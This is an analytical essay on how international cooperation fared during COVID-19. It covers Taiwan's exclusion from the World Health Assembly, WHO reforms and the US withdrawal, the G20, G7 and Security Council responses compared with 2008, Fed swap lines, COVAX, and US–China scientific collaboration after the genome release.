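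Beijing bases its legal case on two resolutions. In 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", whose government had fled to Taiwan in 1949. The World Health Assembly followed with Resolution 25.1 in 1972. Beijing concludes that it represents Taiwan at the UN, and that Taiwan has "no basis, reason or right" to attend the Assembly without Beijing's approval, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026).

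Taiwan and its allies reply that neither resolution mentions Taiwan or authorises Beijing to speak for its people. They are right about the text of Resolution 2758, which settled who holds China's seat. But Taiwan still has no right to attend, because observers need an invitation. Both resolutions were in force throughout the eight years when Taiwan attended, so they cannot rule out observer status by themselves. The ministry more or less accepts this, since it blames the exclusion on the "separatist stance" of Taiwan's ruling party, which it says has removed the political foundation for taking part. Taiwan is kept out because Beijing objects and enough governments support that objection.

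Taiwan's allies tried again during the pandemic. In May 2020 Taiwan agreed to postpone its bid so that the Assembly could focus on the outbreak. When the meeting resumed in November, members refused to put the proposal on the agenda, even though Taiwan had gone more than 200 days without a locally transmitted case.

On 18 May 2026 the Assembly rejected a similar proposal, leaving Taiwan out for the tenth year running. Palau and Paraguay spoke for the proposal and China and Pakistan against it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*. The United States, the most powerful supporter of Taiwan's participation, had left WHO four months earlier, although a law that Trump signed in March 2020 requires American officials to argue for Taiwan's inclusion in international bodies.

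### What information did the exclusion cost?

WHO lost no information through Taiwan's absence on 31 December, because it had the e-mail and also knew of the outbreak from other sources. It matters more that two Taiwanese doctors visited Wuhan from 13 to 15 January with experts from Hong Kong and Macau. One of the doctors, Chuang Yin-ching, told TIME that officials were evasive about transmission until one admitted that there were two family clusters. In one cluster, a man and his wife had both fallen ill, and she could not have gone to the market because of a disability. Chuang concluded that the man must have infected her.

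Taiwan says it passed a "brief summary" of the visit to "like-minded countries", which it will not name. If WHO had received the doctors' conclusion and published it at once, other governments would have had strong evidence of human-to-human transmission about five days before China confirmed it on 20 January. With cases doubling roughly every four days, the outbreak could more than double in that time. But on the day the doctors returned, Wuhan's authorities acknowledged that limited transmission was possible. Most governments then wasted February despite much clearer warnings, so an earlier report would probably have changed little outside East Asia.

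A seat at the Assembly would not have helped much, because the Assembly normally meets once a year, in May. Technical meetings and day-to-day contacts matter more in an outbreak, and Taiwan had only limited access to those even when it was an observer, according to the World Medical Association's *WMA Council Resolution on Observer Status for Taiwan*. Beijing says it approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO's technical activities in the past year, that Taiwan can exchange outbreak information freely under the IHR, and that the alleged gap is a "politically-driven lie". WHO did include Taiwanese experts in two of its COVID-19 networks in January 2020. But if experts need Beijing's approval, Beijing can also refuse it, including during an outbreak that coincides with a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

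Lo suggested that exclusion may even have helped Taiwan, because his agency, worried that it was missing something, searched for information itself. Taiwan had recorded only 440 cases and fewer than ten deaths by mid-May 2020. It published its early measures, so other governments could have learned from them without giving it a seat at WHO.

### New rules, without the United States

The Trump administration also gave WHO's failure to reform as a reason for leaving. The Independent Panel had proposed limiting the director-general to a single seven-year term, to reduce the pressure to please governments before a re-election. The current term is five years, according to Health Policy Watch. The panel also wanted WHO to be able to investigate outbreaks at short notice and publish its findings without a government's approval. Members have not granted these powers. The charge is partly true, but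 only members could make these changes, and many, including the United States, guard their sovereignty closely.

In January 2022 the Biden administration proposed amending the IHR to speed up reporting and verification, and in June 2024 the Assembly adopted a broader set of amendments, which took effect in September 2025. The 2024 amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and needs a coordinated international response. They also set up a committee to oversee how governments carry out the rules, and give WHO a role in helping countries get medical supplies. WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, and it still cannot enter a country without its government's consent.

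The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Secretary of State Rubio and Health Secretary Kennedy argued that they threatened American sovereignty and did too little about WHO's susceptibility to Chinese influence. The sovereignty objection is hard to reconcile with the fact that WHO's recommendations are non-binding. The objection about China has some merit, since the amendments would not have forced China to open its records in 2020, but neither would the older rules. A state that rejects amendments stays bound by the older version, so if WHO is right that the United States is still a member, the country presumably still has to report outbreaks within 24 hours.

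The other main reform is the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025. The United States had played a central role in the negotiations but did not endorse the result, according to Iraola Iribarren's *The United States has officially left WHO*. The agreement addresses the shortage of vaccines and medicines in poorer countries, which the old IHR hardly covered. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, including at least 10 per cent of their output as a donation.

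Governments cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models, one from the African states and one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts with manufacturers and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They differ on where to keep samples and data, who may use them, and when a company starts to owe something in return for access.

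Under the African model, countries or regions would always keep control of their samples and data. If a laboratory in Kenya sequenced a new virus, a German vaccine company would need an access agreement with Kenya or a regional centre, and a contract with WHO to share the resulting products. African negotiators fear that otherwise companies would use the data immediately while poor countries waited for vaccines. Indonesia made a similar complaint over bird flu in 2007.

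Critics respond that companies may be able to find the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate answered that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely and traceable access, and that countries share more confidently when they can see what they get back (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). In January 2020 vaccine developers started work from a sequence Chinese scientists had posted openly, and a requirement to sign contracts first could have delayed them. But if governments expect nothing in return, they have less reason to share the next sequence.

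The latest round of talks ended in November 2026 without a finished text. Negotiators now aim to complete the annex for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even then, the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

### What the American absence has changed

The US withdrawal has cost WHO a lot of money. HHS, the US health department, estimates that the United States paid an average of about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million a year in voluntary contributions in recent years. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and lost nearly a quarter of its staff. Other members agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, which should bring in an extra $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after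 US withdrawal*. That would replace about 13 per cent of the average American payments.

HHS argues that the United States paid a disproportionate share of WHO's costs for decades, and that it can protect Americans better by working with other countries directly. Direct deals give Washington more control over its money, but disease surveillance needs data from nearly everywhere, including from governments that would rather not deal with Washington. The Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the exit would take the country out of WHO's influenza network, whose members share the virus samples used to design each year's flu vaccine. The US CDC has also stepped back from joint work with the European and African disease-control centres, which now rely on bilateral contacts with it.

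It is too early to measure the effect of the American exit on health. WHO had fewer staff when it faced a new Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026, but nobody has shown how much the exit slowed its response.

The effect on American influence is clearer. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on preparing for pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with only Israel and Argentina joining the United States in opposition. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the American delegate objected to references to the IHR and the Pandemic Agreement, among other things. China has promised WHO more money and presents itself as the more dependable member. The United States will lose its vote from the May 2027 World Health Assembly unless it pays its debt first, and the annex on pathogens is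 due to be put to a vote at that meeting.

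## Why did the G20, the G7 and the Security Council do less than in 2008?

WHO could not make the United States and China work together, but their leaders could also turn to other forums, including the G20, which had helped to contain the 2008 financial crisis. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, banks around the world became afraid to lend to each other. An essay in Time argued that governments cooperated then through the G20, that "by and large, that approach worked", and that it was appalling to have abandoned it in the pandemic.

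The comparison with 2008 is fair for the G20 and the G7. The Security Council had no real part in responding to the financial crisis, so it is better to compare its response to COVID-19 with its response to Ebola in 2014.

### Washington and London

The G20 had been a forum for finance ministers since 1999. Its leaders first met on 15 November 2008, when President George W. Bush invited them to Washington. In the White House's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they promised to support demand with public spending and to impose no new trade barriers or export restrictions for 12 months. They also gave their finance ministers a list of reforms to complete by 31 March 2009 and agreed to meet again by the end of April to check on progress.

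Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, hosted the second summit in London on 2 April. PBS News Hour (2009) reported that the leaders pledged $1.1 trillion for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, and for other institutions. The total included $500 billion for the IMF to lend, $250 billion in new reserves that it would create for its members, $250 billion to finance trade, and $100 billion in additional lending by development banks.

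### The video summit of March 2020

King Salman of Saudi Arabia chaired an emergency G20 summit by video on 26 March 2020. Critics were already calling the G20 slow, and Saudi Arabia was in an oil price war with Russia, another member, according to The News International. But Trump had just stopped attacking China in public, and the leaders agreed on a statement. Dawn's *G20 leaders to inject $5 trillion into global economy* (2020) described the leaders as more united than at any time since the financial crisis.

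The G20 leaders said they were "injecting over $5 trillion into the global economy", a figure they reached by adding up what governments were already spending, lending and guaranteeing at home. American measures made up more than $2 trillion of it, and the Senate had passed most of them the night before the summit. Busby (2020), in *What International Relations Tells Us about COVID-19*, called the figure "more of an affirmation of what countries are doing domestically". The summit did not cause this spending, although the spending did help other countries, since Americans use some of their income to buy foreign goods.

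On trade, the G20 leaders asked only that emergency restrictions be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. The number of export restrictions on medical goods more than doubled between mid-March and mid-April. The leaders set no date for another summit and did not meet again until November. Suisheng Zhao wrote in East Asia Forum that disputes between the United States and China prevented a summit in April. Huang and Smith (2020) complained in *Pandemic Response Reflects Unlearned Lessons of U.S.-China Trade War* that the G20 could only issue "unenforceable statements pledging cooperation".

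### Debt payments and new reserves

The G20's finance ministers achieved more. On 15 April 2020 they agreed that 73 of the poorest countries could postpone payments on loans from other governments. A country with $100 million due that summer could pay nothing for a year and then repay it, with interest, over the next three years.

The World Bank's *Debt Service Suspension Initiative* (2022) reports that 48 countries took part in the initiative and deferred about $12.9 billion in debt payments by the end of 2021. In 2020 the relief was worth 0.5 per cent of the participants' GDP, just under a third of what they spent on COVID-19. The World Bank itself paid eligible countries much more, $31.1 billion by June 2021.

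Only one private lender joined the G20's debt suspension initiative. *How the G20 debt suspension initiative benefits private lenders* (2021), by the British campaign group Debt Justice, calculated that 46 countries had paid 77 per cent of the debt payments due to foreign lenders up to June 2021. Private lenders collected $14.9 billion and suspended 0.2 per cent of what they were due. The scheme was voluntary for them, so a bank could collect in full from a country that had more cash because lending governments had postponed its payments to them.

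The ministers could not agree to create more special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF credits to its members in proportion to their shareholdings. Governments can exchange them for dollars or other major currencies. Creating more requires 85 per cent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Proposal for a General Allocation of Special Drawing Rights* (2021). The United States has more than 15 per cent, so it can block any new allocation.

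In April 2020, the United States blocked a plan for the IMF to issue new reserves to its members. In *IMFC Statement by Steven Mnuchin* (2020), the treasury secretary argued that almost 70 per cent of the reserves would go to G20 countries, most of which did not need them, and only 3 per cent to low-income ones. He wanted rich countries to give or lend money to the IMF's funds for poor countries instead. But Reuters' *U.S. opposes massive liquidity IMF boost* reported that Washington was blocking the plan because it would also provide money to Iran and China. India was apparently the only other country with reservations.

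The plan gained momentum only in March 2021, when the United States, under President Biden, backed it, according to Central Banking's *IMF governing board signs off on 'historic' SDR allocation*. The IMF issued $650 billion that August. Low-income countries received about $21 billion (IMF, 2021), or 3 per cent, as Mnuchin had predicted. Yet for some of them the allocation was worth as much as 6 per cent of GDP, and together they received more than the whole debt suspension had deferred. Mnuchin's alternative produced $24 billion in promised loans over 16 months. Governments could have done both in 2020, when poor countries were shortest of cash.

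### The G7 and the "Wuhan virus"

The United States chaired the G7 in 2020, so American officials drafted the statement for the foreign ministers' meeting on 25 March. BuzzFeed News saw an early version, which called the disease the "Wuhan Virus" throughout. It said that China had suppressed scientific data and that the virus "could have been halted or mitigated" if China had not done so. The Americans also wanted the other six members to condemn China, Russia and Iran for spreading false stories about the virus's origin.

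The G7 foreign ministers published separate national statements because Secretary of State Mike Pompeo would not drop the name "Wuhan virus" and European governments refused to use it. WHO had chosen "COVID-19" in February under guidelines that discourage naming diseases after places, partly because such names stigmatise the people who live there.

One European diplomat told BuzzFeed News that the name was a detail and that the ministers agreed on substance. Another worried that without a joint text each government would interpret the agreement differently. That worry was justified, because Britain's list of agreed priorities included helping to fund WHO, and 20 days later Trump halted American payments to it.

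Other G7 officials could still agree. A day earlier, the group's finance ministers and central bankers had issued a joint statement that used the name COVID-19, according to the Associated Press' *G-7 foreign ministers spar over coronavirus amid pandemic* (2020).

### A resolution that took 100 days

Estonia, then an elected member of the Security Council, proposed a statement on the pandemic on 18 March. China, which held the presidency that month, objected that public health was outside the Council's remit, and South Africa had doubts too. The objection was weak, because the Council had passed a resolution on HIV/AIDS in 2000 and had declared Ebola a threat to international peace and security in September 2014, six weeks after WHO declared an emergency. China also read the phrase "full transparency" in Estonia's draft as an attack on its conduct.

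France meanwhile tried to get the five permanent members to agree on a resolution. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020), the talks stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China. On 23 March the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire, which gave the Council something more practical to support. By mid-April France had persuaded the United States and China to accept the name COVID-19.

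Then Trump halted funding for WHO, and American diplomats refused to let the resolution mention the organization. China insisted on naming WHO, pointing out that the Council had done so in earlier health resolutions. Some members asked China to give way because they thought the ceasefire mattered more. Others, including Indonesia and South Africa, thought leaving out the UN's health agency would send a bad signal.

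On 7 May France and Tunisia, which were drafting the text together, replaced WHO's name with "specialized health agencies". They put this wording to the members under a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless somebody objects by a deadline. They believed the United States would accept it, but the United States objected. In the final compromise, the Council referred to WHO even less directly, by saying it had "considered" an April General Assembly resolution that acknowledges WHO's role.

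Russia then complained about a late change, made at American request, that weakened the text's support for easing sanctions. The Council adopted Resolution 2532 unanimously on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. The resolution demanded an immediate end to fighting in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda (United Nations, *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General’s Global Ceasefire Appeal*, 2020) and a pause of at least 90 days for humanitarian aid. It exempted operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other listed terrorist groups.

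A month later Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) judged that the appeal had "fallen flat". An earlier vote might not have stopped any war, but more fighters would have been receptive to it. Colombia's ELN guerrillas, for example, observed a ceasefire in April but let it lapse two months before the Council voted.

### Dollars for central banks

The fastest cooperation of 2020 was between central banks, and it did not need a summit or a joint statement. Banks and companies outside the United States borrow in dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. In March 2020 lenders held on to their cash, and the premium for borrowing dollars through currency markets rose to levels last seen in 2008, according to *The Fed’s Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility* (Choi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021).

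The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded with swap lines. If a euro is worth $1.10, the European Central Bank can give the Fed €1 billion for $1.1 billion and lend those dollars to European banks. It returns the $1.1 billion with interest on an agreed date and gets its €1 billion back, even if the exchange rate has changed. If a European bank fails to repay, the European Central Bank bears the loss.

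The Federal Reserve and five other central banks had made their swap lines permanent in 2013, after using them in the financial crisis. On 15 March 2020 they cut the surcharge on these loans from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points and offered loans of up to 84 days. Four days later the Federal Reserve reopened temporary lines to nine more central banks, all of which had been offered them in 2008. Borrowing peaked at $449 billion in late May, and Europe and Japan accounted for 82 per cent of it.

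The Federal Reserve was also protecting American markets. Foreign governments and central banks were selling US Treasury bonds to raise dollars, and their holdings fell by nearly $150 billion in March, which made trading in those bonds even harder. The Fed set up a facility that let many more central banks borrow dollars against their bonds instead of selling them, though few had used it by September 2021. Choi and colleagues found that the swap lines helped to calm markets and keep credit flowing. But neither China's central bank nor any African central bank had one. Poor countries had to rely mainly on the IMF, which had provided $117 billion in new financing to 85 countries by August 2021.

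### Vaccines for poorer countries

WHO and its partners launched the ACT-Accelerator on 24 April 2020 without the United States or China. The initial goal was to raise $8 billion for vaccines, tests and treatments. Ten days later, governments and foundations pledged €7.4 billion at a conference hosted by the European Commission.

COVAX, the vaccine part of the scheme, was meant to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies. Because COVAX would order several vaccines, countries would not have to guess which one would work. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. China joined in October 2020, and the United States joined after Biden took office.

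By then rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for several times as many doses as they needed. COVAX made its first delivery, 600,000 doses to Ghana, on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. It delivered its billionth dose only in mid-January 2022, so it missed its target by more than half. At that point 36 of WHO's 194 members had vaccinated less than a tenth of their people, according to Global Issues' *UN-backed COVAX mechanism delivers its 1 billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose* (2022). The same report gives the causes as hoarding by rich countries, blocked supplies and companies not sharing their technology.

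Within months the problem had shifted from supply to demand. In May 2022 COVAX's organisers said they had enough doses to protect 70 per cent of people in 91 lower-income countries, but that demand was low, according to CEPI's *COVAX calls for urgent action to close vaccine equity gap* (2022). COVAX eventually delivered 1.97 billion doses, 1.76 billion of them to 87 poorer participants, according to Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023). It closed at the end of 2023 with billions of dollars unspent. Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year-end* reported that by then 57 per cent of people in the lower-income countries it served had received two doses, against a world average of 67 per cent.

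Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, estimates that COVAX doses prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries by the end of 2022. In low-income countries, they prevented three quarters of the deaths that vaccines averted, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths*. Gavi was judging its own programme, but preventing even half as many deaths would be a large achievement. Faster deliveries in 2021 would have saved more people, because many had no protection when the Delta variant arrived.

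### What explains the difference?

| | 2008–09 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| First G20 leaders' summit | 61 days after Lehman's collapse | 56 days after WHO declared an emergency |
| Next leaders' summit | Four and a half months later | Eight months later |
| Export restrictions | None for a year, in theory | Allowed if temporary |
| New IMF reserves | $250 billion, after 11 months | $650 billion, after 19 months |
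| Peak use of swap lines | $598 billion | $449 billion |

People remember the cooperation of 2008 too kindly. Before the London summit, the United States and Britain wanted more public spending, while France and Germany opposed it, and the leaders announced no new stimulus there. Instead they added up their national programmes to reach $5 trillion, the same figure as in 2020. Japan and the EU had promised about $200 billion of the money for the IMF before the summit. The World Bank found in March 2009 that 17 of the G20's members had restricted trade since promising not to. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Assessing the G-20 Declaration* called the Washington summit's text contradictory and noted that the meeting left out nearly all of Africa. Busby's description of cooperation in 2008 as "adequate if not exceptional" seems about right.

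The G20 also had less to build in 2020, because the swap lines already existed and the IMF could already lend $1 trillion. The summits differed most in their follow-up. Both times the leaders gave their ministers work to do, and in 2020 they asked health ministers for a set of urgent actions by April. But the leaders set a date to meet again themselves and check on progress only in 2008.

Who held the chair explains only a little of this. Saudi Arabia was less able than Britain to broker a deal between great powers, but the G20 finance ministers still agreed on the debt suspension under its chairmanship. China held the Security Council presidency only in March, and the resolution remained blocked under the Dominican Republic, Estonia and France. The chair probably mattered most in the G7, where the United States wrote the draft that its allies rejected.

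Finance was easier to coordinate, mainly because governments did not have to give up much. French companies sell more to Germans if Germany spends more in a recession, but France has a million fewer masks if Germany keeps a million. The Federal Reserve can also create dollars immediately and get them back later. Financial cooperation broke down too where somebody had to accept a loss, as with private lenders, or help a rival, as with IMF reserves.

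US–China hostility explains most of the Security Council's delay, but it did not prevent all cooperation. Trump's treasury secretary backed the debt suspension, which depended on China, in the same week of April 2020 that Trump cut off WHO. The Paris Club, a group of mostly Western government lenders, deferred only $4.6 billion of the $12.9 billion total. China, which is not a member, was the largest government lender to these countries, so it probably deferred much of the rest. Rivalry also did not force Washington to block the IMF reserves, since Biden accepted them in 2021, when relations with Beijing were still bad. That reversal supports Busby's view that Trump's own beliefs mattered more than the rivalry.

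Blame was also less of an obstacle during the financial crisis, although the crisis had begun in the American mortgage market. After the London summit, Obama told reporters that his willingness to look at American regulatory failings had given him more influence over the final text. China's leaders made no such admission in 2020, and the United States kept demanding that other governments blame China in joint texts. But Obama could admit failings more easily than Xi, because he had taken office after the crash, while Xi had been in charge throughout the outbreak.

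## Did scientific collaboration between the two countries survive?

Chinese and American scientists worked together without a joint statement from their governments. The two countries were already each other's main research partners before 2020, and their scientists wrote far more joint papers on coronaviruses that year than in the two years before. But both governments used their control over samples, grants and visas to limit this work.

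### The genome

On 3 January 2020 swabs from a Wuhan patient arrived at the Shanghai laboratory of the virologist Zhang Yongzhen. His team sequenced the virus's complete genome within 40 hours, according to TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*. The genome was about 80 per cent similar to that of SARS. Zhang alerted the health ministry, and on 8 January he went to Wuhan and urged senior officials to take emergency measures.

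But the National Health Commission's ban on unauthorised publication was already in force. The Associated Press reported that officials later defended it partly as a way to get consistent results from four state laboratories working on the virus at the same time. Three government laboratories had also sequenced the virus by 5 January, but none published the sequence.

Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney and an old friend of Zhang's, learned of the result on 5 January and expected Beijing to announce it. After six days without an announcement, he rang Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave for Beijing, and asked to publish the sequence. Zhang thought for a minute and agreed. Holmes did not check the file, which he says in Australian Doctor's *Professor Eddie Holmes* "could have been DNA from a blowfly." He forwarded it to a colleague in Edinburgh who ran an online forum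 for virologists, and within an hour anyone could download it.

The state laboratories published their own sequences the next day, 12 January, and Shanghai's health authorities shut Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" that same day. Australian Doctor reports that the closure lasted two weeks, while Zhang denies that it was prolonged and calls the inspection normal. He later suffered demotions, and in 2024 he staged a sit-in after the authorities locked him out of his laboratory, according to Newsday. The protest seems to have worked, since Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab* reported that he was allowed back.

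Another Chinese scientist, Lili Ren of a state institute in Beijing, had tried to share the sequence earlier. On 28 December 2019 she submitted nearly all of it to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* treats this as evidence of Chinese secrecy. But according to Firstpost, GenBank's staff asked Ren for missing annotations and removed the submission from their queue on 16 January when she did not send them. The Chinese ban on publishing may explain why she never replied. Even so, the NIH had the sequence for two weeks before Zhang released it, apparently without noticing what it was.

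The published genome gave Thai scientists a Chinese sequence to compare with the new coronavirus they had found in a traveller from Wuhan. It also let laboratories everywhere design tests. Vaccine developers could start too, because an mRNA vaccine gives cells instructions for making one protein of the virus, and writing those instructions requires only the genetic code. The American company Moderna and NIH scientists finalised their design on 13 January, according to Clinical Trials Arena, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, according to Gigafact. Scientists around the world mapped about 20,000 genomes of the virus within three months, compared with about 1,600 Ebola genomes in three years during the West African epidemic.

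If infections were doubling every 4.2 days, they grew about 2.7-fold in the six days that Holmes and Zhang waited. Dale Fisher, an infectious-disease specialist in Singapore who joined the WHO mission to China, told TIME that the delay looked more like "appropriate verification" than malice. He also said that having a whole genome by early January was outstanding by past standards. Both points are fair, but several laboratories already had matching results, so Beijing had little left to verify. An earlier release would have helped vaccine developers most, though it would not have fixed the faulty American test kits.

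### Counting joint papers

Researchers usually measure collaboration by counting papers with authors at institutions in both countries. *Consolidation in a crisis* (Fry, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,105 coronavirus papers from 2018–19 with 4,327 from 1 January to 23 April 2020, including preprints, which other scientists have not yet reviewed. The share with both Chinese and American authors rose from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent. The 2020 share amounts to about 210 joint papers in under four months, nearly as many as in the previous two years.

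The joint share then fell. *International collaboration during the COVID-19 crisis* (Cai, Fry and Wagner, 2021) tracks published papers until October and excludes preprints. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Joint US–China papers, share of all coronavirus papers | Papers with a Chinese author, share of all | Share of Chinese papers with an American author |
|---|---|---|---|
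| 2018–19 | 3.8% | 24.0% | 16% |
| 1 January–8 April 2020 | 4.8% | 47.4% | 10% |
| 9 April–12 July 2020 | 2.7% | 17.7% | 15% |
| 13 July–5 October 2020 | 2.5% | 16.1% | 16% |

The sharp rise and fall in the first column mostly follow China's output. In the early months Chinese scientists contributed to nearly half of all papers, so the joint share rose even though a Chinese paper was less likely than before the pandemic to have an American author. By the summer that likelihood had returned to about its earlier level. The number of joint papers kept growing, from about 200 in 2018–19 to nearly 1,400 in the first nine months of 2020.

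*Tracking and Mining the COVID-19 Research Literature* gives similar figures from a different set of papers. Americans co-authored 8 per cent of Chinese COVID-19 papers before May 2020 and 13 per cent from June onwards.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the joint share fell because China published less on the topic, because of political obstacles, or for both reasons. The table fits the first explanation better. China's output fell as its cases did, and other countries' output also tracked their case numbers. Politics could still have played a part if Beijing's approval rules kept some Chinese papers from being published.

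American scientists did collaborate less with Chinese scientists. The same data imply that the share of American coronavirus papers with a Chinese author fell from about 11 per cent before the pandemic to about 8 per cent by the autumn. But American scientists were working less with foreigners in general. Wagner, Cai and colleagues (2022) found in *One-year in* that the share of American coronavirus papers with any foreign author fell from 49 per cent before the pandemic to 31 per cent in late 2020. In European papers it fell from 56 to 35 per cent.

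Research teams also shrank at first. The average coronavirus paper had 7.6 authors before the pandemic, 6.1 in the second quarter of 2020 and 7.8 in the fourth. Small groups can write faster, and scientists could not travel to meet new partners. More than 130,000 researchers also entered the field that year, many of whom presumably had no foreign contacts in it. Unlike team size, the share of international papers only partly recovered. It fell from 32 per cent before the pandemic to 19 per cent in early 2020, then rose to 23 per cent by the end of the year.

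### What the counts miss

A joint paper does not always involve much contact between two national research systems. If a Chinese scientist working in Boston writes with a former supervisor in Wuhan, the paper counts as a US–China collaboration. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) cites earlier research which found that Chinese nationals abroad account for a significant share of China's joint papers. Counts of joint papers also leave out a lot of cooperation, such as when Moderna's scientists used a Chinese sequence without writing a paper with Zhang.

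Counts of joint papers also don't measure access to samples or raw data. According to Think Global Health, China withheld H7N9 bird flu samples from American researchers before the pandemic, at a time when joint papers were becoming more common. WHO's 2021 joint report on the origin of COVID-19 had authors from both countries, but its foreign authors never saw all the raw data.

### Pressure from Beijing

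In April 2020 two Chinese universities posted new rules for COVID-19 papers and then deleted them. Under these rules, a paper on the origin of the virus needed approval from the university, then the education ministry, and finally a task force under China's cabinet. Other COVID-19 papers needed only the university's approval, although Times Higher Education's *Question over political control as Covid collaboration falls back* describes central review of all COVID-19 articles.

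Wagner and colleagues suggest that the review may have made Chinese authors less willing to work with foreigners, though they did not test this. Any such effect would have been greatest in research on the virus's origin, because a study of the market's animals needed political clearance, while a doctor in Wuhan could still work with an American colleague to describe patients' symptoms.

### Pressure from Washington

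The United States put pressure on scientists through funding, prosecutions and visas. Since 2014 NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth had passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. On 17 April 2020 Trump told reporters, "We will end that grant very quickly," and NIH terminated it a week later. In 2023 the health department's internal auditor concluded that NIH had terminated the grant improperly.

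But the auditor also found that NIH and EcoHealth had monitored the research poorly. The Wuhan institute never handed over laboratory notebooks NIH had requested, and in 2023 the health department barred the institute from American funding for ten years. The department had good reason to stop paying a laboratory that would not show its records. In April 2020, however, NIH had already cut off one of the few projects that gave Americans a working relationship with the laboratory, just when they most wanted to know what it had been doing.

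The prosecutions had begun before the pandemic. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat the theft of trade secrets and technology. The problem was real, and the department said that 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. But many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding, not spying. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his ties to a university in Wuhan. A month later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, denying that prosecutors had been biased but accepting that the campaign had created that perception.

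The fear spread well beyond the defendants. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) cites a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, in which 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who already felt threatened may have been more likely to respond. Still, scientists of Chinese descent were the most likely to have colleagues in China, and Wagner and Cai think their withdrawal probably accounts for most of the later fall in joint papers.

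The United States had also tightened visa checks on Chinese students and scholars in 2018. In May 2020 Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, and by September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. In 2020 visas for Chinese students fell to 10 per cent of their earlier level, according to Wagner and Cai, but closed consulates and travel bans would have cut them sharply anyway.

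### The trend since 2020

Across all fields, joint US–China papers fell from 2.71 per cent of the world's papers in 2019 to 2.36 per cent in 2021. Wagner and Cai blame politics more than the pandemic, because China's collaboration with Europe kept growing and American scientists had begun turning away from Chinese partners in 2019. This is good evidence, but the American share of world science was also shrinking, and joint US–Europe papers fell from 4.49 to 4.17 per cent between 2016 and 2021. Kitajima and Okamura likewise found that US and Chinese research had rapidly converged and then recently begun to diverge (*Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, 2023).

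Collaboration in artificial intelligence followed a similar path. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to reduced US–China collaboration. It also cites Stanford University's count of joint AI papers, which roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 per cent in the final year.

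China now depends less on foreign scientific partners overall. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that China's output more than doubled from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. The share written with foreign co-authors fell from 23 to 18 per cent, but the number rose from about 140,000 to 230,000. The share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology. If American security rules had caused the decline, it should have been largest in the fields with military uses. Wagner argues that scientists kept the partnerships they valued most and described sensitive work in more careful language. The figures cover China's partners in every country, so they could hide a shift from American to European co-authors.

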